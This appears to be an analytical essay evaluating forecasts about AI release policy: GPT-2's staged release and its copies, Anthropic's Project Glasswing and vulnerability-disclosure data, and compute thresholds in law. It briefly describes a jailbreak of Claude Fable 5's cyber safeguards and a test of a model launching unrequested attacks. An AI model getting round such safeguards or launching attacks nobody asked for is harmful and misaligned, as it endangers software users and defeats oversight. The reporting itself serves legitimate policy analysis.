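OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August the company had said that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Such high accuracy matters because people write most text. If 1% of a million posts are machine-written, a detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of the flagged posts will be human-written. If those rates were 99.9% and 0.1%, about one in eleven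 would be.

By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company had found no code, instructions or cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The lack of evidence could mean that the models were too weak to be worth misusing, that they were too awkward for most people to run, or that somebody misused them without being noticed. OpenAI also learned little about the full model from watching the smaller ones, because it had held the full model back over capabilities the smaller ones lacked.

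It is hard to tell whether the monitoring affected the schedule. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plan to publish the full version within a few months. In November, it said it had kept to the plan. The senior employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final decision. No finding was alarming enough to stop a release, so the process's ability to stop one was never tested.

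### The copies

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The first prominent one was a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which took less than two months to build Grover, a model designed to write fake news. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team published its training code in May but held back the largest models, which researchers could get by emailing the lead author, Rowan Zellers. He told Shevlane that withholding such models was the biggest danger, because researchers would then have no defence ready when an adversary built a better one. OpenAI let only a few selected partners study the full GPT-2 before its public release.

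In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and had never used the main software before. He confirmed in an *Addendum* to his posts that his version was weaker than even the smallest GPT-2, and later that month he decided not to release it.

Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 in August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that they adapted Grover's code and had no previous experience of language modelling. They estimated that a training run cost about $50,000, and they let anyone download their model. They argued that replication was too easy for secrecy to work, and that large models were the best tool for detecting machine-written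 text. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model, CTRL, which was easier to steer towards a chosen topic or style.

Google gave both Leahy and the Brown pair free computing, which removed the cost that should have kept students out. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, told Shevlane that Google wanted research that showed off its own chips, which were then the easiest way to train such models. He said Google's team also asked the pair to publish quietly, to avoid press stories about it giving out "dangerous compute". OpenAI's plan depended on the restraint of everyone who could train a large model, and OpenAI had no influence over Google, which had a commercial reason to help them.

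Other groups did limit what they released. Hugging Face, an AI company committed to open publication, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released only a version the size of OpenAI's medium model. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code without the weights.

Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success". He estimates that malicious actors had to wait 4 to 7 months longer to download something like the full GPT-2. The forecast that withholding the model would limit the first copies and allow time for discussion came true, but it was easy to meet because OpenAI never said how few copies or how much time.

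### Clark's assessment, five years on

OpenAI's monitoring supports Clark's claim that the listed misuses came later than the company expected, at least for the first nine months. Beyond that, his complaint about timing relies on his memory of what his colleagues expected, since the 2019 post gave no dates.

He also thought the misuses had been less significant than OpenAI expected, "at least so far", and that the internet still had its integrity. He wrote this in June 2024 and gave no figures. Systems have become far more capable since, so his judgement may not hold in 2026. Updating it would take more than a count of AI-assisted influence campaigns, because a campaign can produce thousands of posts that hardly anyone reads. A fair test would also measure how many people the campaigns reached and whether they changed what those people believed or did. Even that evidence would not show whether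 the 2019 forecast was right about the severity of the harm, because OpenAI never said how much harm it expected.

OpenAI's list also left out low-grade content generated to make money online, which in Clark's view was probably the most disruptive use of language models up to 2024. That use did not require malice. OpenAI had allowed for uses it could not yet anticipate, so the omission does not make the list wrong, but such a general caveat does not make it a better forecast.

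Clark explains that the team had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Few groups had OpenAI's skill and money, and misuse grew when simple tools such as ChatGPT let ordinary people use the technology. OpenAI had listed ease of use as a consideration in May 2019, but as something that differed between model sizes. Making the same model easier to use turned out to matter a great deal. Clark also regrets that OpenAI tested people's reactions to synthetic news but ran no experiment to support its claim about impersonation.

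The copiers' statements give some support to his suspicion that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth" and that this made copying it more attractive. The Brown students were openly testing OpenAI's strategy. But other causes also contributed, including Google's free computing and a general move towards larger models that had started before GPT-2.

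The number of copies also does not measure the risk of misuse. If OpenAI had published everything on 14 February, people might have built no copies at all, but anyone could have downloaded the full model that day. Clark's argument is stronger as a point about skills, because people who might have just downloaded GPT-2 learned to build it and could use that knowledge on later models.

Finally, he argues that nobody can control a technology whose price falls so fast. He starts from a public estimate that GPT-2 cost $50,000 to train in 2019, the same as the Brown students' figure, and reckons that by 2024 it would have cost $250. He doubles both numbers to be cautious, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) gave an even lower figure of around $20 for training a GPT-2-class model. Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024)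 shows that this was the cost of training the smallest version, so it is not comparable with the $50,000.

Clark's numbers imply a 200-fold fall in training cost over five years, or a halving about every eight months. At a steady rate, the full model would still have cost more than $20,000 to train in November 2019. His argument is strong against any plan to keep a model like GPT-2 scarce for years, but much weaker against a nine-month delay.

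### Publication norms

Some people defended the delay while agreeing that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this case to Leahy in June 2019. He thought a machine that produced babble would do little harm. But he expected someone to eventually build something truly dangerous, and thought that by then researchers should be used to waiting when a colleague raised a safety concern.

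Leahy had already spent about an hour on a call with OpenAI, whose staff told him more about possible misuse, but he was still inclined to publish until Shlegeris's argument changed his mind. This is direct evidence that an appeal to norms can persuade someone who rejects the immediate safety case, but it comes from one person who had little to lose. Commenters on *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post about the episode, pointed out that his model was too weak to matter. One suspected that holding it back let him feel part of history, while the post's author thought his reasons were genuine.

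The companies provide better evidence. AI21 thought the risk of fake news was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. This is stronger evidence of a norm than restraint by a company that shared OpenAI's fears, which might have held back anyway. Shevlane also found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook had each held back models because of possible risks. His source at OpenAI attributed NVIDIA's decision to fear of bad publicity. It is unclear how much of this restraint GPT-2's staged release caused, especially as companies can have commercial reasons for keeping a model private.

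The change did not reach everyone. Universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing, and Shevlane describes progress across the field as slow. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum, held a dinner for researchers and managers to discuss whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing. The guests did not agree, although one manager from a major company was keen to look into adding such a check. In a 2020 interview for the thesis, the senior OpenAI employee predicted that within two years it would look very odd that researchers had once released everything openly. In 2022 Stability AI still planned to publish the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, after a first stage in which people could use it only on a hosted service. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days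 into that stage.

OpenAI itself predicted in August 2019 that combining staged release with sharing models with partners was likely to be "a key foundation of responsible publication". The idea lasted. In 2026 Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, though the concern by then was cyberattacks rather than fake news.

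## Early access for defenders: Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Nearly all software contains vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that could let an attacker break in. An exploit is a working way to attack through a vulnerability, and a patch is a correction that removes it. Defenders and attackers search for the same vulnerabilities. A software maker that finds one first can write a patch before the flaw becomes public, but attackers who find it first can use it until somebody notices.

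By April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was very good at finding security flaws in software. Given a short instruction and access to a program, the model reads the code, identifies possible flaws, tests them and writes a report with a working exploit. Anthropic had not trained it for this, and the skill came with better general reasoning about code. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had a similar model.

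*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists twelve launch partners for Glasswing, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and promised another $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 mainly to give researchers time to talk, whereas Glasswing's partners had specific work to do during the delay.

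### What Anthropic expected

The central forecast was that early access would put defenders ahead. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described this as an "asymmetric advantage" for the most important defenders. It did not specify how large the advantage would be, so even a small lead would make the forecast correct. By then, open-source projects had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and the company expected many more patches soon.

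Anthropic was more specific about how long the lead might last. At launch in April, it estimated that another company would release a model with similar cyber abilities in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that "many other AI companies" would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. These forecasts need separate grades because the first was about the first rival and the second was about many. The April range runs from October 2026 to October 2027, and the June range from December 2026 to June 2027.

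The June post also expressed hope that defenders would have a permanent advantage. This is an aim, and it would be too early to grade even if it were a forecast.

### Firms with the model and firms without it

The best evidence on the central forecast comes from Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, who used Chinese technology firms as a comparison group because they could never join Glasswing. Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms had barred companies under Chinese control from all its models, for reasons unrelated to Glasswing.

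His data come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the international public record of software flaws. Each entry lists the affected company, the date and often the finder, and other catalogues show whether attackers used the flaw. Mosk counted the flaws published each month from October 2025 to September 2026, six months either side of the launch, for 13 American organisations (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) and 267 Chinese firms. He also tried adding Russian firms, which Anthropic bars too, but the nine in his sample had published only 10 flaws in total and made no difference.

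The method is difference-in-differences. Suppose an American firm goes from 30 published flaws a month to 90, while a Chinese firm goes from 4 to 6. The American count tripled, but the Chinese count also grew by half, for reasons unrelated to Glasswing. Dividing 3 by 1.5 gives an estimated effect of 2, a doubling. Mosk did the same calculation with logarithms, where the division becomes a subtraction:

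effect = (ln A₁ − ln A₀) − (ln C₁ − ln C₀)

Here A₀ and A₁ are the American counts before and after the launch, and C₀ and C₁ are the Chinese ones. He added 1 to each count because the logarithm of zero is undefined and many firms have months with no flaws. The result was 0.784. Since e raised to that power is about 2.2, disclosures by the firms with access had more than doubled relative to those by the Chinese firms.

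This estimate is right only if the two groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without Glasswing. Nobody can observe that, but Mosk checked whether it was plausible. The groups' trends had not diverged significantly before the partners got the model, and he found no effect when he reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier. The estimated increase was between 100% and 140% whichever one of the 13 organisations he left out, so no single organisation was responsible for it.

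The number of flaws that could do serious damage rose about two and a half times, so the extra flaws were not trivial. A company reserves a CVE number when it confirms a flaw. The median wait from then to publication fell from 75 days to 22, so the extra flaws do not look like a backlog.

Mosk also looked for signs that companies could not keep up. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws found by outside researchers to software makers, records the dates of each report and patch. The firms with access patched these flaws as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which pass patches on to their users, did not noticeably slow down either.

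### How much of the increase came from Mythos

The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size depends on the comparison. Disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to 26 large firms from outside China. That comparison stops in May, before the programme expanded, so it misses the months with the biggest increases. Mosk also counts Cloudflare among the 26 firms without early access, but Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare had already used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs. Including Cloudflare would make the effect look too small.

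Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change starting that month, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. This adjustment probably overcorrects, because partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

It is also unclear how much of the increase Mythos Preview caused, given who found the flaws. On average, each of the 13 organisations published about 29 flaws a month before getting access and 116 afterwards. Their own security teams found 28 of the extra 86, outsiders found 36, and the records do not name a finder for the rest. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, yet flaws credited to unaffiliated individuals rose by about 75% relative to those at Chinese firms. Mythos Preview may have helped the organisations check outsiders' reports faster. Other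 AI tools or greater attention may also have raised the count. The clearest sign of the model's own effect is the rise in flaws found by the organisations' own teams, from about 4 a month to 32.

Higher spending may also explain part of that increase. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Glasswing brought a surge in spending on the search for flaws, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. That possibility considerably weakens the claim that withholding this particular model gave defenders their lead, but it hardly affects an assessment of the whole programme, since the credits were part of it.

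Anthropic did not choose its partners at random. They were among the world's largest software makers and had big security teams, while even the 27 best-known Chinese firms published about five flaws a month on average. China also has stricter disclosure rules, which since 2021 have required software makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days and barred researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. A permanent difference in rules would not bias the estimate, because the method compares changes, but a tightening of China's rules in April would have. Mosk found no sign of such a tightening. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, 62 a month compared with 46 before.

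A larger problem is that the number of published flaws doesn't show how much safer products have become. Nobody knows how many flaws are left, so a doubling of disclosures might remove most of them or hardly any. Many discoveries also never reach the public list. Mosk's data contains no Cloudflare flaws for April and May, when the company was finding thousands of bugs. A patch also protects only the people who install it, and the study does not measure how many do.

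### Attackers' use of the new flaws

After the launch, the share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, even though publishing more flaws might have helped attackers by telling them where to look. The drop was about two thirds of the pre-launch share of 1.4%. Most of it was in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers are already using when the flaws become public.

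The partners published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, and this number did not change significantly after the launch, so attacks did not necessarily fall by two thirds. If attackers exploit 6.5 of 340 published flaws, the share is 1.9%. Publishing twice as many flaws while attackers still exploit 6.5 would lower the share to 1.0% without preventing any attacks. A flaw that a model finds by scanning code is also unlikely to be a zero-day, whereas companies often learn of zero-days because somebody is attacking them.

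Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". It was statistically significant over one month but not three when compared with Chinese firms, and over three months but not one when compared with large firms elsewhere. The counts can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

Encouragingly, there is no evidence that attackers rushed to use the new flaws, although an industry scoring system rated them about as likely to be exploited as older ones. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days seen by September, so any preventive effect of finding flaws early may take longer to appear.

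Early access also affected independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws in other companies' software. Mosk followed about 7,200 of them. Those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. The partners still received more outside reports overall because newcomers more than replaced these researchers. A decline that began earlier may account for part of the 57% drop. If the shift is real, it benefited other companies' software, an effect Anthropic's forecasts had not mentioned.

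### Open-source projects and the missing patches

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The results there look much worse. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a November analysis in which Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck went through Anthropic's public ledger of findings. The models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and the ledger contained 7,349 entries. After Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn entries, 5,276 remained, of which 217 were fixed.

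Poireault writes that less than 0.5% of all candidates have been fixed. The correct figure is 0.57%, but the choice of denominator matters far more than this difference. Most candidates are suspected flaws that nobody has checked, and volunteers cannot patch flaws that Anthropic has not reported. The 217 fixed entries are 4.3% of the 5,083 that were either reported or fixed.

The number of fixes is also in dispute. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws on 2 November, nearly three times as many as Garrity found in the ledger.

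| Count of fixed flaws | Compared with | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217, from the ledger | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 217, from the ledger | 5,276 remaining ledger entries | 4.1% |
| 217, from the ledger | 5,083 reported or fixed | 4.3% |
| 629, from the dashboard | 5,087 reported | 12.4% |

The ledger and the dashboard already disagreed in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger and the dashboard showed 421. He suspected that AI had helped to compile the ledger and that nobody had checked it properly. Delay could also explain the gap, since Anthropic withholds a flaw's details for about 45 days after a patch, and the ledger may not mark the flaw as fixed until then. The two sources also show different trends. The ledger shows that open-source projects fixed only 15 more flaws between September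 and November, and Garrity concluded that fixes had stalled, but the dashboard shows an increase of 208 over the same period.

Poireault also goes too far in calling all 5,276 entries validated. Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without review by outside security firms, and it warns that these may include false alarms. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 94.2% of them to be real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

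Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had received 45 reports by November. He had analysed 34, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed but of low severity. Experts have checked curl more thoroughly than almost any other program, so a model may find more in other projects. His experience shows that a report can take up a volunteer's time even when there is nothing to fix.

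*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) had already complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. Anthropic's defence was that the industry normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, to protect users. That defence was reasonable in June but is weaker in November, because many of those periods have ended. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) counted ten findings that had already passed the 90-day limit without being published.

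Anthropic's forecast that many more patches would come soon has partly come true. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave early figures of 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By Anthropic's count, the number of fixes had grown more than sixfold by November and the share had doubled, but about seven in eight reported flaws still had no known patch.

### Why the two sets of results differ

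Mosk studied mainly large companies fixing their own products, while Garrity studied mostly volunteers receiving reports from a stranger. A company can give the model's findings to paid staff who know the code, but a volunteer has to check whether the report is real and write a patch in spare time, often with reports from other AI tools waiting. Anthropic gave this explanation in May, after some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By contrast, business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because the code was their own.

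The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, was also a launch partner, so its figures provide a small check on this explanation. The projects that Mosk attributes to it published about 9 flaws a month before the launch, 13 in April and May, and 9.5 from June to September. Over the same period, Microsoft went from 100 a month to 592. This fits with open-source projects having less capacity to use the findings, though the Linux Foundation is only one organisation.

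Some of the contrast comes from how each researcher counted. Companies usually publish a flaw together with its patch, so most flaws in Mosk's data already had one. Garrity started with every suspicion the models had raised. The large companies would also look worse if counted Garrity's way. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 organisations. Mosk's finding that patching did not slow down therefore applies only to published flaws, and there may be a large backlog of unpublished ones.

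The evidence partly supports the forecast that defenders would gain an advantage. Large partners found and published more flaws than they otherwise would have, before attackers were using most of them. Anthropic's models found flaws in open-source software much faster than people could deal with them. Neither study shows that successful attacks became rarer.

### The length of the lead

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no model had completed before Mythos Preview. Axios reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2, and that GPT-5.5 did better on some shorter hacking exercises. Anthropic had expected its lead to last at least six months, but these results suggest that it had nearly disappeared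 by the time GPT-5.5 was released.

AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later received a stronger one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives new results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, with GPT-5.5 doing slightly better than before. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also published scores on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws into working attacks. Mosk reports these scores, along with results from ExploitGym, a similar academic test.

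| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 32-step attack, first results | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The same attack, later results | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| AISI's other simulated attack | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ExploitBench score | 57.2 | 40.7 |
| ExploitGym, working exploits from 898 flaws | 157 | 120 |

Ten attempts are too few to separate two models reliably. If the models were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as wide as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time. AISI's shorter tasks had become too easy to separate them. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest of these, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. The ExploitBench and ExploitGym results are more informative, because they cover many flaws and neither model was close to a perfect score. They show a clear lead for Mythos Preview.

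Epoch AI combined about fifteen such tests and estimated that the version given to Glasswing's partners was seven months ahead of the trend in AI cyber skills, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If progress had followed the trend, a typical leading model would have matched Mythos Preview around November 2026, within the range Anthropic gave at launch.

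Whether GPT-5.5 already counts as "similar" depends on the test, and Anthropic does not seem to have named one. Anthropic's April estimate was much too long judging by AISI's first results, but it still held in the summer on ExploitBench. These tests mostly measure skill at writing exploits. Defenders mainly needed help finding flaws, where Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage was less clear. The model's main benefits may have been fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

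Less has been published comparing models released since then. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models performed like closed ones from four to seven months earlier. A joint test by AISI and CAISI that month also found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was behind the leading American closed models. In September AISI tested how often GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, launched attacks that nobody had asked for, but the test did not compare its skill with Mythos Preview's. The period in Anthropic's June forecast began only on 2 December, so it is too early to say whether many companies will have such models in time.

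Defenders can keep their lead over attackers after a second company catches up, as long as attackers can't use that company's model. OpenAI put strict limits on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave less restricted versions only to defenders it had vetted. Defenders would lose their lead sooner if somebody found a reliable way around such limits, which soon became an issue for Anthropic as well.

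### Wider release and a government order

The 2 June expansion gave access to Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released two newer models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 went to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. Anthropic had added safeguards to Fable 5 to prevent its use in cyberattacks.

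On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Mythos Preview was not affected. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

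The order did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By its account, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor flaws, all previously known, and said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that if every model were recalled over such a narrow weakness, nearly all new releases would stop.

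No one can judge who was right without the government's evidence. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it had also said when it released Fable 5 that perfect protection was probably impossible. Its description of the jailbreak shows why the safeguards are hard to design. Glasswing's partners were supposed to ask a model to find and fix flaws, but an attacker could make the same request and exploit the flaws it found before a patch was ready.

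The order also showed that Anthropic's plan had assumed the company would decide who got access and when. There had been a warning in early May, when Axios cited a report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Anthropic's forecasts covered how fast its rivals would move, but not the possibility that its own government would take a newer model away from defenders three days after they got it.

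## Rules triggered by training compute

The American order of June 2026 named two models that Anthropic had already released. Lawmakers who want safeguards in place earlier need a rule that identifies risky models in advance, including ones nobody has built yet. Since 2023 they have usually chosen a compute threshold.

### From parameters to legal duties

To find out whether a threshold applies, a developer estimates the model's training compute and compares it with the line set in law. For language models, the standard estimate is:

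C = 6ND

Training compute in FLOP (C) is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

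6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on nearly as much text, 14.8 trillion tokens. This model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so N is 37 billion:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give about 6 × 10²⁵ operations and rank DeepSeek-V3 above Llama, although DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of Llama's training compute.

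An NVIDIA A100 chip running at full speed can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). At that rate, a thousand chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B is above it, so the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the threshold amount, so its developer has only the duties that apply to general-purpose models of any size, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Neither model reached 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Above that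 threshold, companies had to tell the American government about their training plans and security, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

### What proponents and critics expected

Heim and Koessler published their paper in May 2024, a month before the EU adopted its Act and seven months after Biden's order. They argued that training compute was the best available way to find models that deserve a closer look. They expected a threshold to filter out the much larger number of models very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, and to spare start-ups and universities because compute is expensive. They estimated that a 10²⁵ FLOP training run cost about $7 million and a 10²⁶ FLOP run about $70 million, counting only the rent for the chips.

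Proponents also expected thresholds to be practical. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing how the model works. A developer who used less compute to evade the rule would normally end up with a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler thought that the thresholds would very likely need updating, but that the direction was unclear. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold. The reasons to raise one are that cheaper chips bring smaller developers above it and that experience may show that models near it are harmless. Biden had told his commerce secretary to update the American criteria "as needed on a regular basis", and the Act requires the Commission to amend the European threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

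Their riskiest forecast was about post-training, the work developers do on a model after the main training run, including RLHF. They accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but thought it unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others that had used orders of magnitude more compute in the main run. They expected that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would probably be gradual, and they advised regulators to count only the compute used in the main run.

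The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the opposite forecast in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that cleaner data and better training methods were making small models more capable, and that researchers were bad at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. A threshold could be so low that it covered too many models, or so high that it had no practical effect. She preferred a threshold that adjusted automatically to each year's models, used alongside other measures of risk.

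Some of Hooker's evidence supports her case, but much less strongly than it appears to. She points out that Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which had about 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so by the 6ND formula Falcon used only about five times as much compute.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argued that thresholds would give developers one more reason to find ways of using less compute. This forecast is hard to grade because developers already had strong reasons to do so. DeepSeek, for example, was working under American limits on chip exports to China.

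### How many models crossed the lines

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had reported using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Outside estimates suggested there were several others. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, which tracks AI models and their training, had identified 33 models above that threshold and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out.

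Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers would grow. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts of the cumulative totals, with 90% ranges in brackets.

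| Line | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning's model gave 23 for the end of 2024, so Epoch AI's count of 33 in mid-2025 is about halfway from there to their forecast for the end of that year. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test because the count had already reached about 30 when they published in April. If even half of Epoch AI's 22 doubtful models were above the threshold, the forecast would have been too low. They report that their 90% ranges contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the model to data from those years.

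A better test is due at the end of December 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. This is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24, but the two forecasts are not independent because both rely on Epoch AI's database.

So far, the 33 models above the EU threshold are less than 1% of the more than 3,700 that Epoch AI tracks. But the threshold no longer marks the frontier. The largest training run when Heim and Koessler wrote, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about five times the threshold. The largest that Epoch AI knew of in 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about fifty times. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028, which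 would be much easier for a regulator to plan for.

The forecast about small developers held up at least until mid-2025. Twelve companies made all 33 models, and no universities did. Most of the twelve were very large companies such as Google, Meta and Huawei, and the smallest were well-funded start-ups such as Mistral. Small developers will be less protected as chips get cheaper. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the rate Heim and Koessler cite, their $7 million training run would cost about $3 million by late 2026.

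Compute is easy for developers to measure but harder for outsiders. Only nine of Epoch AI's 33 entries have estimates that it calls high-precision. Where companies publish too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly place the model above the European threshold. For its wider database, Epoch AI says that even its "confident" records may be off by a factor of three.

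The public therefore usually cannot tell whether a model near the threshold is above it. This does not refute the forecast that outsiders could verify compute, because Heim and Koessler had in mind cloud companies with records of how customers used their chips. Public counts may also miss models that companies keep for internal use, which may still fall under the Act, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

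### Capable models below the line

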